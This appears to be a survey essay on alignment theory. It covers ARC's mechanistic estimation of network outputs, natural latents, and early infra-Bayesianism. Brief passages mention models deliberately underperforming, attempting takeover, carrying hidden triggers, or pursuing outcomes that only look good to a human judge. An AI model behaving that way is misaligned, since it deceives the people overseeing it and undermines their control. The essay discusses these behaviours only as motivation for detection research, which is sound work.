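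The best method tested that used the model's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on ordinary samples, splits the activity in the last hidden layer into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from one run with the second part from any other, so 100,000 runs give 10 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking each one.

Both versions of importance sampling did best, the decomposition came next, and plain sampling and a simple Gaussian fit did worst. The decomposition, which assumes independence, improved on plain sampling, but less than importance sampling did, even though importance sampling ignores the model's structure. The decomposition used only the last hidden layer and could only recombine activity from earlier runs.

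### A new goal

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for when a mechanistic estimate was good enough. It then adopted random sampling as the standard. Averaging 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single run, so 10,000 runs correspond to an ε of 0.01. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always meet this standard.

ARC states it for networks whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to predict the network's average output over all x for a given c. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator for which the following holds. For every setting of the weights, there is an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

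- the estimator takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

The context prevents a trivial solution. A short explanation could simply state a single average, but it can't list the averages for an enormous number of contexts.

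ARC asks only that the estimator match random sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and its output on each of the 1,024 settings of those bits is effectively a coin flip. The explanation can specify which bits matter, but the estimator still has to check the settings. If it has time for 512, it uses those results and guesses 50–50 for the rest. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure.

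The new goal is testable because anyone can count an algorithm's operations and compare its answer with that of a very long sampling run. The conjecture is harder to refute because a better estimator may exist even if one does worse than sampling, and because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Repeated failures would count against the research program but would not settle whether the conjecture is true.

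### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC's main algorithm is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and third-order ones measure lopsidedness. For a Gaussian, or bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

If the input to a single ReLU follows a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), the output is zero half the time and has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The output's average square is 0.5, half that of the input, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or about 0.341. Calculating these figures doesn't require running the unit on any input.

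For a whole network, the second-order version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the means, variances and covariances of the inputs.
2. At each layer of weights, calculate the means, variances and covariances of the weighted sums.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, treat those sums as jointly Gaussian. Calculate each output's mean and variance as above. To get the covariance of two outputs, multiply the covariance of their sums by the probability that each sum is positive.
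4. Repeat until the last layer and return the mean of the output.

For example, if two sums have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.2, step 3 estimates the covariance of their outputs as 0.2 × ½ × ½, or 0.05. The exact figure is 0.053.

The Gaussian assumption can cause larger errors. Suppose a second ReLU receives the first one's output minus 1. Its true mean output is 0.083, but treating its input as Gaussian with mean −0.601 and variance 0.341 gives 0.046. The real input is lopsided, since it equals −1 half the time and has a long tail above that. A third-order term corrects for this. It equals one sixth of the input's third cumulant (0.326) times the third derivative of the Gaussian estimate with respect to the mean (0.709), which adds 0.039 and brings the estimate to 0.085.

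A wide network needs less correction because each sum combines hundreds of outputs, which makes it nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The squared error shrinks like 1/n^K, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order the algorithm tracks. This result required two refinements, which ARC says it found only because it was trying to beat sampling. The algorithm calculates variances separately from covariances, as in step 3, and tracks one extra summary number when K is odd. ARC's analysis predicted that without these refinements the error would stop shrinking as networks got wider, and experiments confirmed this.

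### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tests the algorithm on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate layers of weights and ReLUs. The main experiment used networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256, random weights and Gaussian inputs. The true averages came from about 17 billion sampling runs.

The paper proves that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, the best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the speed advantage is proportional to n. The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, but the experiments gave similar results with ReLUs and two other common functions.

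With 4 hidden layers, the best versions typically beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With 8, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads the samples evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

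The researchers also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU layer with units that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They compared a third-order version of the algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the probability. It stayed more accurate than the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

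This result is much better than the one from 2024, but the two tests are not comparable. The 2026 baselines did not include importance sampling, which performed best in the 2024 test. The rare event in 2026 was also the far tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, which suits an algorithm that starts from Gaussians. A hidden trigger in a trained model could be a very different kind of event.

The paper's last experiment was mechanistic distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another without seeing any examples. Cumulant propagation estimates how far apart their outputs are on average, and gradient descent adjusts the student to reduce the estimate. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same number of operations per step. They suggest this is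 partly because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The estimate's errors may also push in the same direction at every step, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel out.

### Speed and depth

The algorithm compares better with sampling by operation count than by running time. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton notes that it often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware. Most of the running time goes on a small share of the operations, which run in slow Python code, and ARC expects that more engineering would fix this.

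Depth is a more basic problem. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly agree. Doubling a network's depth would then multiply the squared error of a third-order estimate (K = 3) by eight, while sampling error would stay the same.

ARC's contest is partly an attempt to find a better method. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC said in advance that it strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid it. If a sampling method wins the contest, that would be evidence against ARC's view, though not decisive, since the best submission may not be the best possible algorithm.

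According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 used 32-layer networks of width 256 and offered $50,000 in prizes. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by a participant, cites a write-up based on a scan of 1,405 graded submissions. In that scan, 864 submissions scored better than the write-up's own, and nearly all of those had no public documentation. Many outsiders have evidently tried the problem, but few have publicly explained what worked.

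Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). This cuts the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which should favour ARC's approach. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so the outcome is still unknown.

### What trained networks would need

Training starts from a random network, so ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. ARC does not have this yet and expects it to be much harder.

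Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. In a layer of 256 units, an algorithm can track all of the roughly 2.8 million groups of three units, but not the roughly 280 million billion groups of ten. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" that points out which high-order terms matter, and to update the advice with each gradient step. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this version works as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse, and the useful structure would then be in the scrambled result.

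ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used a very wide network with a single hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants might not be the low-order ones. It instead approximates the network by a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. By late 2025, ARC believed it could learn the coefficients during training, but it still had to find an efficient way to add up the terms they produce.

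Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* in August 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He said that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have explained one with 432 weights, but the code is private, so outsiders can't check whether the explanation meets ARC's standard.

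The algorithm is also hard to apply to real data, because it starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has a formula for human text. Christiano proposes using machine learning to model the data and then analysing the AI mechanistically against that model. He accepts that the analysis would depend on how well the learned model generalises.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Simulated billiard balls might collect on one side of the table for no apparent reason, for example, but mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprise of this kind. The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so he hopes gradient descent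 can explain the behaviours it finds.

If both bets succeed, an estimator could reveal a model that was holding back. In Christiano's example of a chess program, the estimated chance of winning would drop in positions where the program wasn't trying to win, even though the estimator would never report the lack of effort itself. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model began to attempt a takeover.

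Christiano considers the second bet much riskier. The historical record supports it less well than the first, because people did eventually find explanations, but doing so may have taken an enormous amount of work. The record also covers only phenomena that people could notice and describe. Gradient descent isn't limited to these, so it may find behaviours whose explanations are far longer than anything in mathematics. Cryptography also raises the concern that a network's final weights could hide their structure.

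The results on random networks provide almost no evidence about the second bet, because random weights have no learned structure. ARC itself says that the explanation in this case might as well be empty. The relevant evidence is the work on trained networks, where ARC has not yet succeeded.

One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, the unlikely claim that any puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. The version of the matching sampling principle that covers training supports his reply, since it requires an algorithm that can follow a particular training run and keep up with it, not one that can explain any network from scratch. This makes the bet more plausible, but nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm for a network with every layer trained. Christiano says ARC is prepared to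 give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

### Scores on the survival traits

As of October 2026, the program scores 1 for empirical contact, because ARC has compared its mechanistic estimates with measurements only on networks built for the purpose. The 2024 experiments used language models, but their methods relied on sampling. The program scores 2 for modest scope, because ARC has settled a bounded question about wide random networks and hopes to extend the answer to trained ones. It scores 1 for closeness to real training, because its algorithms deal with weights and, in distillation, a loss, but not with real data or the optimiser's effect on the weights. It scores 1 for outside users, because the contestants work at ARC's invitation. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's 2025 paper on the no-coincidence conjecture could justify a 2 if they worked independently of ARC.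 The program scores 1 for an early signal of failure, because ARC can measure whether its methods lose to sampling but has set no deadline for beating it on trained networks. Under its earlier goal, the program would have scored one point lower on empirical contact, modest scope and closeness. The change of goal also moved ARC's experiments from small language models to random networks, which are easier to analyse but less like the systems ARC is worried about.

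## Natural latents and the question of shared concepts

ARC's estimators are meant to predict what a network will do whether or not anyone recognises the concepts inside it. John Wentworth and David Lorell study the concepts themselves, asking when a person and an AI system that make the same predictions must also describe the world in matching ways. Their answer relies on a kind of variable they call a natural latent. The main theorems are short and convincing, but there is little evidence that real networks meet their conditions.

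### Three claims in one hypothesis

The theorems grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that drops detail, as the temperature of a gas drops the position of every molecule. In the wording that LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes, the hypothesis contains three claims that could be true or false separately:

- the summary claim: for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system;
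- the convergence claim: a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries;
- the human-concept claim: those summaries are the concepts that people normally use.

The standard example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules multiply any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer with imperfect knowledge of the starting state soon can't predict anything beyond what the energy, volume and number of molecules imply. John Wentworth, in *The Plan* (2025 update), argues that this limit applies to a superintelligence or an alien as much as to a person, because it is a fact about the gas.

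Mathematics supports the three claims to different degrees. Wentworth's telephone theorem backs the summary claim by showing that information can travel far through a system only if the system approximately conserves it, but how much a forest or a stock market conserves still has to be measured. A theorem supports the convergence claim for agents whose models meet certain conditions, but only experiments can show whether real minds meet them. The human-concept claim is entirely empirical, since two AI systems could converge on summaries that no person has ever used.

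### What alignment would gain

The 2023 version of *The Plan* describes how this could make AI safer. Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to look inside networks reliably. They would then search an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's general planning ability towards that goal.

This requires the AI to have an internal concept that corresponds to something people would choose. Accurate predictions don't ensure that, because two models can make the same predictions about every observation with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell trace the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If a theorem guaranteed a match for some concepts, researchers would know before looking that the AI had them.

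Even then, they would have to pick out the right one. An AI that has a concept of good outcomes probably also has a concept of outcomes that look good to a human judge, and the second may be just as natural as the first. A theory of shared concepts can't settle which of the two a training process has made the AI pursue.

### Entropy and mutual information

The definitions of mediation and redundancy use two quantities from information theory. Both measure uncertainty in bits.

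The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten independent tosses have 10 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, or H(X) − H(X|Y). It is zero when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction when Z is already known.

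For example, suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 90% of the time. Knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the world has two observable parts, X1 and X2. A latent, Λ, is a variable that an agent uses in its model but doesn't observe directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

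- mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0, so that once you know Λ, neither part reveals anything more about the other;
- redundancy: H(Λ|X1) = 0 and H(Λ|X2) = 0, so that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. In the gas, temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated chunks. You can work out the temperature almost exactly from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no information about those in the other.

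A variable can meet one condition and fail the other. Any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant across those patches. But the patches share much else, such as the lighting, so they are not independent given the colour.

### The two pictures

Alice draws green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds his own purple lines. Suppose the green lines take 10 random bits to describe, and each set of purple lines takes another 10, independent of everything else.

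Each picture then has 20 bits of entropy, and the two together have 30, because the green lines count only once. Their mutual information is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10 bits. If you know the green lines, each picture has 10 bits left and the pair has 20, so what they still share is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. The green lines therefore mediate. Anyone can read them off either picture, so they are redundant too. Other candidates fail in at least one column:

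| Candidate for Λ | Bits the pictures still share, given Λ | Bits of Λ missing from Alice's picture | Bits of Λ missing from Bob's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the green lines | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant (no information) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's whole picture | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both pictures | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Real systems rarely have an exact natural latent, which exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part alone, with the same result, and the parts are independent once you know its value. For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, only a constant can be calculated from either bit alone with the same result, and a constant explains none of their 0.53 bits of mutual information. A copy of one bit is a slightly better approximate latent. It explains all of the mutual information, but knowing only the other bit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty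 about the copy.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, written by a newcomer to the field, calls natural latents finicky to find because the useful cases are nearly always approximate. The theory therefore depends on whether its results still hold with small errors.

### Why a mediator determines the shared variable

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same world. Alice has a natural latent Λ. Bob has some other variable M, and we know only that M mediates between the two parts. The central theorem is that M determines Λ.

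The exact proof takes three steps:

1. Because Λ is redundant, Alice can calculate it from X1 alone or from X2 alone, and both calculations always agree.
2. Because M mediates, X1 and X2 are independent once M is fixed. The two calculations are therefore independent as well.
3. Two results that are independent and always equal can take only one value. If they could take two, they would sometimes differ. So for each value of M there is a single possible value of Λ.

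In the picture example, Bob might remember only the green lines, all of Alice's picture, or both pictures. He can recover the green lines in every case, because any variable that explains what the pictures share has to contain them.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her mediating variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he has chosen. Bob could have chosen X1 or X2, since X1 and X2 are independent given either one. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. In this setting, only natural latents give her this guarantee.

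If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves approximate versions of this and two related results. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and the largest one that is redundant across them. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many minds to use natural latents. A system with limited memory would favour the smallest summary that still predicts well, and a system with unreliable inputs would track whatever it can recover from any of them.

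### How errors carry over

If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's variable still leaves little uncertainty about Alice's:

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

The right-hand side is the sum of the errors in the three conditions. To see why the bound holds, suppose Bob knows M and then sees X1. He is still missing at most H(Λ|X1) bits of Λ. What he learned about Λ from X1 consists of information that X1 and X2 still share given M, which is at most I(X1;X2|M) bits, and information about Λ that X2 doesn't contain, which is at most H(Λ|X2) bits. If each error is 0.01 bits, Bob is missing at most 0.03 bits of Λ when he knows only M.

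Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The first batch determines its own majority result, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins close to fair. The bias should therefore leave at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result. A direct calculation gives about 0.04.

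The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions about the observable parts and agree on how to divide the world into those parts. Bob's variables must also explain everything the parts have in common. The error grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping many observations into a few large chunks.

The theorem also limits only how much information is missing, not how much computation it takes to extract the rest. If a network stored the green lines in encrypted form, its variables would still determine them, but nobody without the key could feasibly translate them. ARC faces a similar difficulty with scrambled weights. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

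### Exact and stochastic natural latents

The coin's bias is a candidate natural latent that mediates perfectly between the two batches, but it fails redundancy as defined above because no number of flips can determine it exactly. After 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin, an observer knows the bias only to within about 0.016 either way.

A looser condition is that each batch adds almost nothing to what the other reveals about Λ, meaning that I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are both close to zero. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet this condition stochastic and those that meet the original condition deterministic.

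If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the first 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second 1,000 add about 0.5. The error is therefore half a bit whichever batch comes first, however long the batches are. If the observer has seen 999 of 1,000 flips, the error falls to about 0.0007 bits, which is the information the last flip adds. But this is a weaker kind of redundancy, because it relies on nearly all of the data instead of any one part.

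The majority result is the opposite case. Either batch nearly determines it, but it leaves most of the information that the batches share unexplained. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time will both almost always give a majority of heads.

Stochastic latents are easier to find, but deterministic ones give a better guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents in an earlier paper, from 2024, and later said this forced an "ugly and confusing caveat" on every result. They wanted a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with only slightly larger errors.

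In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent is easy to turn into a deterministic one. If Alice's variable is the green lines plus the result of an unrelated coin toss, it is a stochastic natural latent, and dropping the toss leaves a deterministic one. The approximate case was much harder.

### The withdrawn proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof, and they spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August they announced a solution in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They replaced the original latent with a fresh sample conditioned on one of the observable parts, improved it until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and then merged any values that led to the same predictions.

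One reader illustrated the idea with temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but if both appear at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether it is colder than that. This yes-or-no variable is the deterministic latent that the theorem guarantees.

The September post presenting the 2025 paper relied on the proof, which Wentworth and Lorell thought let them write the whole paper in terms of deterministic latents without losing generality. They later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

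In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how they found the flaw in the proof. They had meant to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they set out to understand each step and improve the result. After about 20 hours they found a step that failed. It was supposed to increase the errors by no more than a small multiple, but with Lorell's help they built examples in which the increase had no limit. The theorems about deterministic latents didn't depend on this step and still held, but they were no longer known to cover the stochastic cases.

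Harwood and Gillen then searched numerically for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. For pairs of yes-or-no variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For pairs of variables with three values each, the largest reliable ratios were about 1.79. They also came close to a proof for the case of two yes-or-no variables that are each equally likely to be yes or no.

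They hoped to prove the conjecture in general from three simple latents that exist for any pair of variables, namely a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. A reader ruled this out with an example that has the same structure as Alice and Bob's pictures. All three latents have an error of 10 bits there, while the green lines have none.

In August 2026 Lorell published a proof that he had spent about a month getting language models to write in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, and the proof passed that check. It shows that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Another researcher confirmed that the proof also covers his own earlier formal statement of the conjecture. Contributors using newer models soon cut the multiple to 96, and one of them extended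 the result to any number of variables. One example needs a multiple of at least 1.948.

The conjecture is therefore true, but the result has little practical use so far. In the coin example, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. The two batches share only 3.9 bits, so a constant latent already has a smaller error than that. A bound of about twice the bias's error would be useful for the coin. Lorell considered the proof unfit for human readers and gave no written explanation of it, so nobody has learned much about why the result holds. One contributor who improved the result doubts that it matters much to the wider program.

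### Direct tests on trained networks

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of mediation and redundancy on the variables inside a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell suggested one in 2025 but reported no results. A stochastic natural latent and its two observable parts form a trio in which each variable mediates between the other two, so researchers could search a dataset for such trios.

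Such a test would be difficult because a network doesn't store its concepts in separate labelled variables, and conditional entropies are hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions. As *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out, language models have also learned mostly from human text, and natural latents depend on the environment. If a language model turned out to have human concepts, it might have copied them from the text, and a system that learned about the physical world by itself might have different ones.

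### Do different networks learn similar representations?

The indirect evidence comes from comparing networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared representation of reality. They gave pairs of networks the same items, listed each item's nearest neighbours inside each network and measured how much the lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models also overlapped more with vision models when the items were captioned pictures.

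The best score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or a weak resemblance.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested a stronger version on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent passages. They learned to translate embeddings from one model to another without any matched pairs of examples, which would be impossible if the models arranged passages in unrelated ways. But all the models had learned from broadly similar text, so the result is weaker evidence about minds with different experiences.

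A re-test in 2026 was less favourable. Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures rise with network size, whether or not the networks have become more alike. Centred kernel alignment, for example, is a widely used measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two networks that assign unrelated random numbers to 1,000 items score about 0.09 on it if each uses 100 numbers per item, and about 0.8 if each uses 4,000. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks still matched on which items were close neighbours, even between vision and language, but not on the distances.

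Together, the three studies support a modest version of the convergence claim, but they provide little evidence about natural latents in particular. Two networks could agree on neighbours without having any variable that meets both conditions. They could also share a natural latent and still score badly if one labelled its values in an order that put different items next to each other.

The evidence for the human-concept claim is mostly informal. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the candidate meanings before they heard the words. They also cite the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models, many of which people can interpret. Both points fit the hypothesis, but neither tests it on a mind that had the chance to develop different concepts, because babies have human brains and language models are trained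 on human text. This evidence bears little on the summary claim, whose best support is still physics.

### The 2023 critique and later objections

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the program in March 2023, before natural latents existed. They argued that Wentworth's theorems at the time fell well short of his main claims, partly because they didn't handle approximation, and that the program had run few experiments and engaged little with related academic work.

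The mathematical complaint now has a reasonable answer. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in December 2023, they said that handling approximation had been a major missing piece. The 2025 theorem also supplies part of the case for convergence, though only for agents that satisfy its assumptions. Wentworth says that experimental feedback comes from ordinary physical systems, because researchers can check whether the mathematics fits them. This is a sensible way to improve a definition, but no one has used it to make a prediction about an AI that a measurement could refute.

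Later critics objected that everyday concepts such as "dog" aren't redundant across atoms, because no single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. The founders accept this and have looked for a weaker condition, for instance that a random 2% of the atoms should be enough. The obvious version fails because information can be spread across a system so that any 2% of the parts reveals it but no single part reveals anything. They can avoid the problem by choosing larger parts, such as random groups of 1,000 dogs, each of which reveals roughly what dogs in general are like, but then somebody must already know which animals to put in the groups.

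Another reader of the 2025 update thinks the plan will fail for the concepts that matter most. Love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different design might have no reason to develop them. He also criticises Wentworth for jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and thinks he would learn more by patiently studying many particular concepts.

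I think the first objection is more serious. The theorem applies to variables that both agents need to explain what they observe. An AI might need some concept of love to predict human behaviour well. But people also use such concepts to decide what to value in situations nobody has yet observed, and agreement on predictions doesn't settle those decisions.

### Where the program is going

Wentworth wrote at the end of 2025 that natural latents were a major foothold, but that his and Lorell's main focus had moved to finding the next one. In one direction he describes, researchers start from the physical world and ask which properties of a system make certain summaries suit it. In the other, they start from trained networks and look for general laws about how patterns in data become structure in the weights, so that they could learn about the world's natural summaries by looking inside networks.

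Most of the progress has been on the physical side, where large problems remain open. Natural latents specify which information a good summary should contain, but not how a mind would represent it. For example, they may identify pressure and temperature as the variables in a gas law without giving the law. It is also unclear how to generate a realistic sample of the underlying detail from a summary.

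Wentworth understands the network side less well. He thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary tool there. One commenter objected that the theory describes a Bayesian learner instead of gradient descent, and Murfet's group faces the same objection. The two programs would share this weakness if Wentworth came to rely on the theory.

### Scores on the survival traits

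As of October 2026, the program scores 0 for empirical contact, because the numerical searches tested a mathematical conjecture and nobody has compared a prediction about a real or artificial mind with a measurement. It scores 2 for modest scope, because Wentworth and Lorell have worked out when one agent's variable must be a function of another's, and hope to build a theory of abstraction on that result. It scores 0 for closeness to real training, because the theorems contain no weights, loss or optimiser, and their observable variables represent parts of the world instead of a training set. It scores 2 for outside users, because Harwood and Gillen derived their own results with separate funding, although they used the formalism to repair the theory, not to study a network. It scores 0 for an early signal of failure, because Wentworth has named physical systems as a source of feedback but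 has not said what finding would count against the idea.

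## Infra-Bayesianism and learning when no hypothesis is true

The theorems about natural latents apply to agents that already predict the world equally well. Infra-Bayesianism starts from a more basic problem, which is how an agent should learn and act when every complete description of the world it can consider is false. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel let the agent use partial descriptions and judge each action by the worst result those descriptions allow. They have proved that such an agent can learn in several simple settings, and in May 2026 another group reported the first working version. Both results are still far from the systems alignment researchers worry about.

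### Realizability

The standard guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true and has nonzero prior probability. If realizability holds and the learner follows a fixed policy, its predictions end up matching what happens. Without realizability, its predictions may never improve.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with coin flips. A learner assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the learner settles at 50%, which misses the pattern but is the best its hypotheses allow. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), more data never fixes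 its predictions. After the eight tails, the learner has seen 5 heads in 15 flips, so it gives heads a probability of 35%, and 16 heads follow. It then gives tails 33%, and 32 tails follow.

Gelb argues that any agent in the real world is in a similar position. A learner has to calculate with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner, but the world contains the learner and is therefore more complex. Other agents make this worse. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because Bob's model would have to include a perfect model of Bob. An AI that reasons about changing its own code faces the same obstacle.

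A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes test a hypothesis without being able to calculate its predictions in general. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and reports either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if every pair of points in the network is connected, the first answer is the number of points and the second is 1, so a single query shows which one the box reports. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

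### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you can choose between bets that each pay $100.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning | Worst case | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30/90 | the same for every urn | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 60/90 | no black balls | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 30/90 to 90/90 | no yellow balls | $33.33 |
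| Black or yellow | 60/90 | the same for every urn | $66.67 |

People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single probability distribution explains both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red. The second implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow wins in both of its bets and so makes no difference. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the problem, and Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, makes the same point with a two-urn version.

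People who choose this way are avoiding Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability can be assigned. A credal set represents this uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. For this urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between black and yellow. Kosoy requires a credal set to be closed and convex, so it includes its own boundary and any mixture of its members. The maximin rule picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value, which produces both of the popular choices.

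The rule can also favour tossing a coin. Betting only on black or only on yellow guarantees nothing. But if a fair coin decides between the two bets, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the guaranteed value is $33.33.

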